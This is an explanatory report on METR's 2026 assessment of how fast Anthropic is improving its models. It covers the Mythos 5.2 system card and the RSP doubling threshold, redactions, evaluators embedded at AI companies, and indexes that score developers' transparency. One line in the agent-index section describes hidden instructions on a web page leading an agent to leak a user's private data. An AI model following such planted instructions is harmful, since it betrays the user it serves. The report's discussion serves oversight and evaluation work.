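METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

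In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer. METR added that it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace.

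The report's best-known figure is METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

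The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress and so made the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The 1.9 figure measures growth in scores from every cause, so it is not the amount by which AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of the causes, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Non-AI factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, then 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7. This calculation is rough because the 80% is a subjective judgment and the causes may reinforce one another.

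Employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may fail.

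In July, METR (2026) had published an estimate of researchers' productivity that allowed for part of this problem. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI multiplies their output of code by eight, their overall productivity rises, under a standard economic formula, by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if each researcher became 2.8 times as productive, the company's models would not necessarily improve 2.8 times as fast.

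### Does the Mythos 5.2 card contradict METR?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's report. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that nearly matches METR's.

| | METR's assessment | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card |
|---|---|---|
| Progress compared with the earlier pace | 1.9 times | 1.88 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.62 to 2.28 |
| Newest model considered | Model 4, unreleased | An unnamed internal model, presumably Model 4 |
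| Conclusion | Overall pace has probably about doubled | Use of the model does not double the pace |

The two conclusions differ slightly in scope. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its own use of Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3, was doubling the overall pace of its AI research. METR was estimating the total pace at a company that also had the newer Model 4. If AI as a whole had multiplied the pace by only about 1.7, Anthropic's narrower statement could well be true.

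However, the threshold in Anthropic's RSP concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, so one model's share of the increase is not enough to determine whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's own estimate is quite uncertain. When the company repeated its calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met, and wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought the company appeared to have crossed it.

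Anthropic set a limit of 2 and measured 1.88, with an interval extending to 2.28, so it has not shown that it is below the limit. Anthropic can reply that the other 68 results were below 2, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers also supports caution. Anthropic could avoid this argument next time by specifying beforehand whether the central estimate or the top of the interval has to reach 2.

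The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It wrote in the update that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The RSP applies when the company will "observe or expect" the acceleration, so Anthropic can explain the two statements by saying that it had not yet observed a doubling but expected one. Its expectations probably did not change overnight, though, and a customer who read only the system card would have missed the more important conclusion. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, so a rule unrelated to AI safety may have produced the clearer disclosure.

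Mowshowitz also suspects Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to stay below 2. METR tested an early version of Model 3 for the card, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference is weak evidence of a motive. Weakening the public version would do little to slow progress inside Anthropic if staff could keep using the stronger one.

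METR's contribution to the card shows how outside testing can still depend on the developer. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain. Some of its evidence was Anthropic's account of its test results, including the claim that the model solved "a clear majority" of a set of internal research tasks. A reader who sees METR's name in the card could easily assume that METR ran those tests.

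Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard safety claims that others can cleanly verify. The threshold of 2 is more precise than most safety claims companies make, but informed readers still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it.

### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

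Brinsa also reports METR's calculation that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe this as about two rather than below two. The public sentence was not necessarily false, but Anthropic had removed the doubt that readers most needed to know about, and only someone with both versions could have noticed.

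In its May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR had agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

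### Who chose, who paid and who redacted

Anthropic invited METR to carry out the November assessment. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access and tokens (credit for using their models). METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis. Its need for access probably threatens its independence more than the tokens do, since a company may not invite back an evaluator that angers it.

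METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the missing material mattered. It reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

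Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is partly persuasive, since METR is also worried about rapid acceleration. But it would justify hiding almost any evidence about what causes the acceleration, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Someone with no commercial stake, such as a government institute, could have judged which passages were dangerous to publish. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

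A company with a right to redact can also delay publication, because the evaluator has to wait while the company reads the draft. METR published one week after finishing its work, so there is little sign of delay here. In October, METR had proposed that developers commit to timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

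Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge them publicly without revealing what the company removed. These terms are clearly better than those for METR's review of the misalignment section in the August report, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to that review before the new arrangement and expected different terms in future.

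Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons under these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier have access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only one so far.

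Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is similar, but unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its inspectors, and METR cannot order the company to fix anything.

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement before making its promise. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

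Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external audit can help a board even if the company keeps the findings private, but it is then much less useful to customers.

| Arrangement | Can findings be published? | Can the company redact? | Results made public |
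|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pilot | Broad summary only | Yes, and evaluators could not independently disclose it | Summary, October 22 |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Yes | Any non-public information; METR could disclose that it happened | Report, November 5 |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Yes, without approval | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Not established |
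| SecureBio at Anthropic | With Anthropic's approval | Not established | Pilot review of the previous Risk Report |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The November report does not count as a result of the September pledge. McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. OpenAI's pilot does not count either, because it ended a month before the company made its pledge.

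### Models that never reach release

On November 27, Axios reported that some employees believed certain internal models could not be released safely. A company that agreed with them would keep such a model internal, so it would have no launch that called for a system card. Documents tied to release are therefore seriously biased, because they cover the models a company considers safe enough to sell and can omit those that worry it most.

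A model can also do important work long before its release, or without ever being released. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Staff could use such models to write code for later ones while customers had only the card for an older model.

Leaving out these internal models can change the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the internal models suggests a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic came to the same view in the Mythos 5.2 card, dropping its earlier explanation of a one-time jump. Even an outsider who carefully studied every public model could have misjudged how much time remained to prepare for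 stronger ones.

Under its RSP, Anthropic covers some internal models in its Risk Reports, and large developers send California confidential summaries. METR (2025) announced a broader approach in a progress report, with plans to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the AI agents these companies used internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR could publish that assessment without waiting for a product launch, but the period it covered ended months before Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4.

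With little effort, developers could routinely publish the date on which each model became available to most of their employees. METR used this date for Anthropic's models in its November assessment, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Outsiders would then at least know that a model existed and how long staff had been using it, even if the company kept the model's abilities secret.

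## 2023 to 2026: how outsiders score and compare developers

METR could study Anthropic's internal data because the company gave it access. Most outsiders who compare developers rely on public documents and whatever the companies choose to send them, which they convert into points, percentages or letter grades. Their results can differ widely. For example, xAI scored 14 out of 100 for transparency in one index and nearly 80% in another.

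### How Stanford's index awards points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies that build general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the index to provide data for a muddled debate and to track whether developers become more or less transparent over time.

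The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. Only ten of the 100, five on risks and five on safeguards, match the core of a system card. A company earns one point for publishing its risk tests at release, the same as for naming whose computers it trained the model on.

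For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six more themselves and left out the other ten. One of those ten had replied that its staff were too busy, and another that it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Two members of the team then independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion.

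Each company then had a week to respond to its marks. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 answers, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Part of a score therefore depends on how much effort a company makes to engage with the index.

### Three editions, two yardsticks

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Model scored in 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Granite 3.3 | IBM |
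| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Claude 4 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Gemini 2.5 | Google |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | o3 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Not scored | Not scored | 26 | Qwen 3 | Index team |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | Medium 3 | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 | Grok 3 | Index team |
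| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | | |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because the team changed its method. In 2023, it used only information that was already public. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public did learn more, but the new information was in reports written for the index, so someone who read only the model card would have missed it.

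For 2025, the team kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many requirements became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its language model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Other points became easier to earn. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of a given type of data, and may get credit for explaining that a supplier holds the missing information.

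The set of companies scored also changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports a 17-point drop in the average score. Most of that drop occurred because low scorers such as xAI and the image company Midjourney joined and several high scorers left. The nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, from about 55 to 49. This smaller fall reflects a mix of new questions, new reporting arrangements and real changes in what companies disclosed.

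Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, mentions the new criteria but concludes that transparency has declined since 2024. That is probably true of some companies, but the averages alone can't show that it is true of the industry.

### Did Meta and Mistral really disclose less?

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is fairly good evidence of a change in conduct. The company wrote its own report in both years, so the reporting method stayed the same. Wan and colleagues also name five subjects on which Meta had disclosed information for an earlier model but disclosed less, or nothing, for Llama 4:

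- how much hardware it used for training;
- the instructions it gave to people who created training data;
- the stages of the model's development;
- the aim of each stage;
- which behaviours it permits, restricts or prohibits in the model.

Five examples can't account for all 29 points Meta lost, and the new questions probably explain some of the rest. In 2024, Meta and IBM were four points apart. In 2025, both again wrote their own reports and faced the same new questions, but they finished 64 points apart. Stricter questions could have lowered both scores, but they can't easily explain why IBM gained 31 points while Meta's score fell.

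Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the index team had to compile the 2025 one. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high on average as those the team compiled, partly because only the company knows some of the answers. Mistral's flagship also changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. Mistral did become less open by closing the weights and declining to write a report, but neither change shows that it withdrew 37 points' worth of information it used to publish.

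The team could have removed much of this doubt by scoring the 2025 reports on the old indicators as well as the new ones. It did compare companies' answers on the nine unchanged indicators and found clear losses in disclosure. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

Readers also learn little about catastrophic risk from a high score. IBM's 95 is the highest in the index's history, but the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from its report cover subjects such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal data. Only four of the 13 companies published risk tests at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and did not earn the point for publishing tests at release, but it still scored higher than OpenAI overall.

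### Letter grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgment instead of a fixed count. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, used this evidence to grade the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

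| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba | D | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

Judging by the institute's descriptions, none of the ten indicators behind the information-sharing grade covers whether a developer published a system card or other safety document with its latest model, when it did so or what the document contained. Two indicators cover standing technical documents: the system prompt, which is the background instruction that a deployed model receives, and the specification of how a model should behave. Five cover voluntary cooperation, including signing the EU's Code of Practice, keeping the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's own survey.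 The other three cover incident reporting, what company leaders say about extreme risks, and lobbying on safety laws.

One of the five cooperation indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The domain therefore measures policy views as well as openness, since a company could publish everything it knows about its models and still oppose the prohibition.

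Release documents count for more under risk assessment, where reviewers consider tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tried to draw out its model's best performance, and whether outsiders took part. That column is the best place to start when judging whose system cards are most useful, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are tied in it.

Expert reviewers can recognise a weak test that would score well on a checklist. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential and sets no weights, so outsiders can't work out why a company got a D instead of a C. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and averaging limits any one person's influence, but readers can't check how much any reviewer's views affected the grades. Because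 of the June cut-off, the grades also don't cover Anthropic's August Risk Report or OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

### Checking promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the conduct of the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the original text. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

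Seven of the 30 indicators concern the reports on new models. These are the fairest part of the scoring, because companies had promised to publish this information. For the other commitments, they had promised to act but not to publish proof. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for instance, but some may have good security that they kept private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that future commitments require companies to show publicly how they have met them.

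The study gives each company one mark per indicator rather than one per model, so it can't show whether a company reported on every significant new model, as the White House asked. It also stops at December 31, 2024, before the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. In September 2023, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the scope of the promise to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Under that wording, a company can't excuse a missing report by pointing to a rival's stronger model.

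Several smaller projects follow promises and policies between the big studies.

| Project | What it records | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list of frameworks | Which companies have published a safety framework | December 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | How good the published frameworks are | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | What companies do to prevent catastrophic risks, including their safety research | September 15, 2025 |
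| AI Safety Claims | Technical assessments of companies' safety claims | September 1, 2025 |
| Seoul commitment tracker | How far companies have kept their Seoul promises | Not established |

AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims are both projects of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. Their last known updates came before SB 53 took effect and before Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, so readers may mistake an old judgment for a current one. The Future of Life Institute still used AI Lab Watch for its summer index, but had to add newer research itself.

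A list of published frameworks has a different limitation, because a company stays on it however much it weakens its policy. Anthropic's 2026 revisions to the RSP would not have changed METR's count of companies with frameworks. Tracking such changes requires saving every version and comparing the wording.

### Standards for the documents themselves

None of these scores measures the quality of a particular test in a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, addresses this for benchmarks of a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a card, and outsiders can use it to judge the result.

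*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. Developers had written all three before STREAM existed, so they broke no rule by leaving details out. STREAM's narrow scope helps it show whether readers have enough information to trust a biology score, but it also means a developer could meet all 28 criteria and leave out cyberattacks altogether.

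*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly to help readers trace and compare scores. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

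Outsiders seldom repeat the tests. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations did report the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A number in a system card may be honest and still depend heavily on settings that the card doesn't give. The 2025 Stanford index found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

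The AI Agent Index covers products built on models, such as assistants that browse the web and make purchases. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents, using evidence up to the end of 2025. They did not rank the developers by a single score.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. The researchers found public information for about 85% of all fields, so an overall completion rate would have hidden these gaps. For browser agents, 64% of the safety fields were empty.

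An agent can be dangerous in ways that its underlying model is not. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might make an agent leak the user's private data. That risk depends partly on the agent's tools and permissions, which the model's system card may not cover. SB 53 does little to fill this gap, because it generally doesn't require a company that builds an agent on another company's model to publish a transparency report for the agent.

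### Why xAI scores 14 in one index and about 80% in another

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI to score the documentation of 50 models. For each subject on a list, a program searches the public web and passes what it finds to three language models, which each label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label is the one used. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

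The first reason for the gap is timing. Stanford scored xAI on Grok 3 and gave it no points for risks or safeguards, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model card for the later Grok 4.1. xAI had started to publish more by then, so some of the difference reflects real improvement.

Differences in weighting affect scores even more. The Atlas gives 49 of its 100 points to critical risks, safety evaluation and risk mitigation, while Stanford's risk and mitigation categories are worth ten points. A company that publishes a thorough safety card but nothing about its training data, energy use or customers could earn nearly half the available points in the Atlas from the safety sections, but only about a tenth in Stanford's index.

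The Future of Life Institute also placed xAI low, and timing can't explain that because the institute's evidence ran to June 2026. The institute considered whether xAI's safety work was adequate as well as whether xAI had written about it. Its reviewers found "gaping holes" in the company's evaluations, including no data on automated AI research. The Atlas has no item for automated research, so that gap doesn't lower xAI's score there. It also has no item for whether breaching a safety threshold would affect a release.

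The automated scoring may also be too generous. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six companies for the Stanford index. On average, for each company, the agent found useful information that people had missed on 13 indicators and overlooked information that people had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The Atlas has no such step, and Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking its scores against human ones. The number of subjects is also unclear, because their text gives 23 but their table of weights lists 36.

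The Atlas is still useful for finding subjects that developers neglect. Across the 50 models, developers lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucinations and child safety. Judging by all three indexes, xAI had begun to write about many of the expected safety topics by late 2025, but expert reviewers still found the underlying work poor.

### What page counts hide

Some people compare developers by page count instead of scoring them. In July 2026, people were citing 319 pages for Claude Fable, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. These figures are unconfirmed, and they would be a poor comparison even if they were exact. Fortune and TIME had earlier reported different lengths for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

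The larger problem is deciding which documents to count. Google published both a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, so a single page count might cover one or both. For Gemini 4 Argon, the card has 14 pages and the separate report has 217. Counting only the card makes Google's documentation appear to have halved since Gemini 3, while counting only the report makes it appear to have grown eightfold.

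OpenAI's count is low partly because its cards rely on earlier ones. The count also excludes the August update for GPT-5.6, which came after the figures began to circulate. Anthropic's count excludes its long Risk Reports.

A report's length also doesn't show what it covers. Only a little over 50 pages of Meta's report on Muse Spark assess severe risks, and a biosecurity expert could learn more from a shorter report devoted entirely to those risks.

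Longer answers don't always contain more information. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had grown longer over the years, in part because companies now explain why they won't answer. Anthropic gave the same statement for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. A better comparison would check each developer's documents on one danger, such as help with biological weapons, against a standard such as STREAM.

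### Does anyone separate required from optional disclosure?

None of these instruments systematically separates what the law requires from what companies volunteer. The study of the White House commitments comes closest, because each indicator quotes a promise, but it covers only one set of promises and ends before California's SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to the relevant provisions of SB 53, the EU Code and the New York and Illinois laws, but only as background, and told them to use their own judgment. A company can therefore get the same credit for obeying a law as for volunteering something.

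Mamirov and colleagues call the percentages in the Atlas "compliance", which could mislead readers. The percentages measure compliance with their own list, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that xAI has met 80% of its legal duties. The list draws partly on Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which sets out technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models have separate requirements.

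Wan and colleagues aligned the training data questions in Stanford's index with the summary that EU law requires developers to publish, and they expect the law to raise scores from 2026. If it does, the rise will show that the law works, but not that companies have become more willing to share.

A developer's score could stay the same while its optional disclosures decline. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, earns one point per disclosure and scores 40 in one year, with 10 points for disclosures the law requires and 30 for optional ones. The next year, a new law requires 12 disclosures it had never made, and it drops 12 of the optional ones. It still scores 40, though its optional disclosures have fallen from 30 to 18.

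An index could show this by recording next to each point which text required the disclosure on the day the company made it. For promises and published frameworks, this would mostly take careful record-keeping. It is harder for SB 53 because the law's threshold depends on computing power, which Stanford found was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about.
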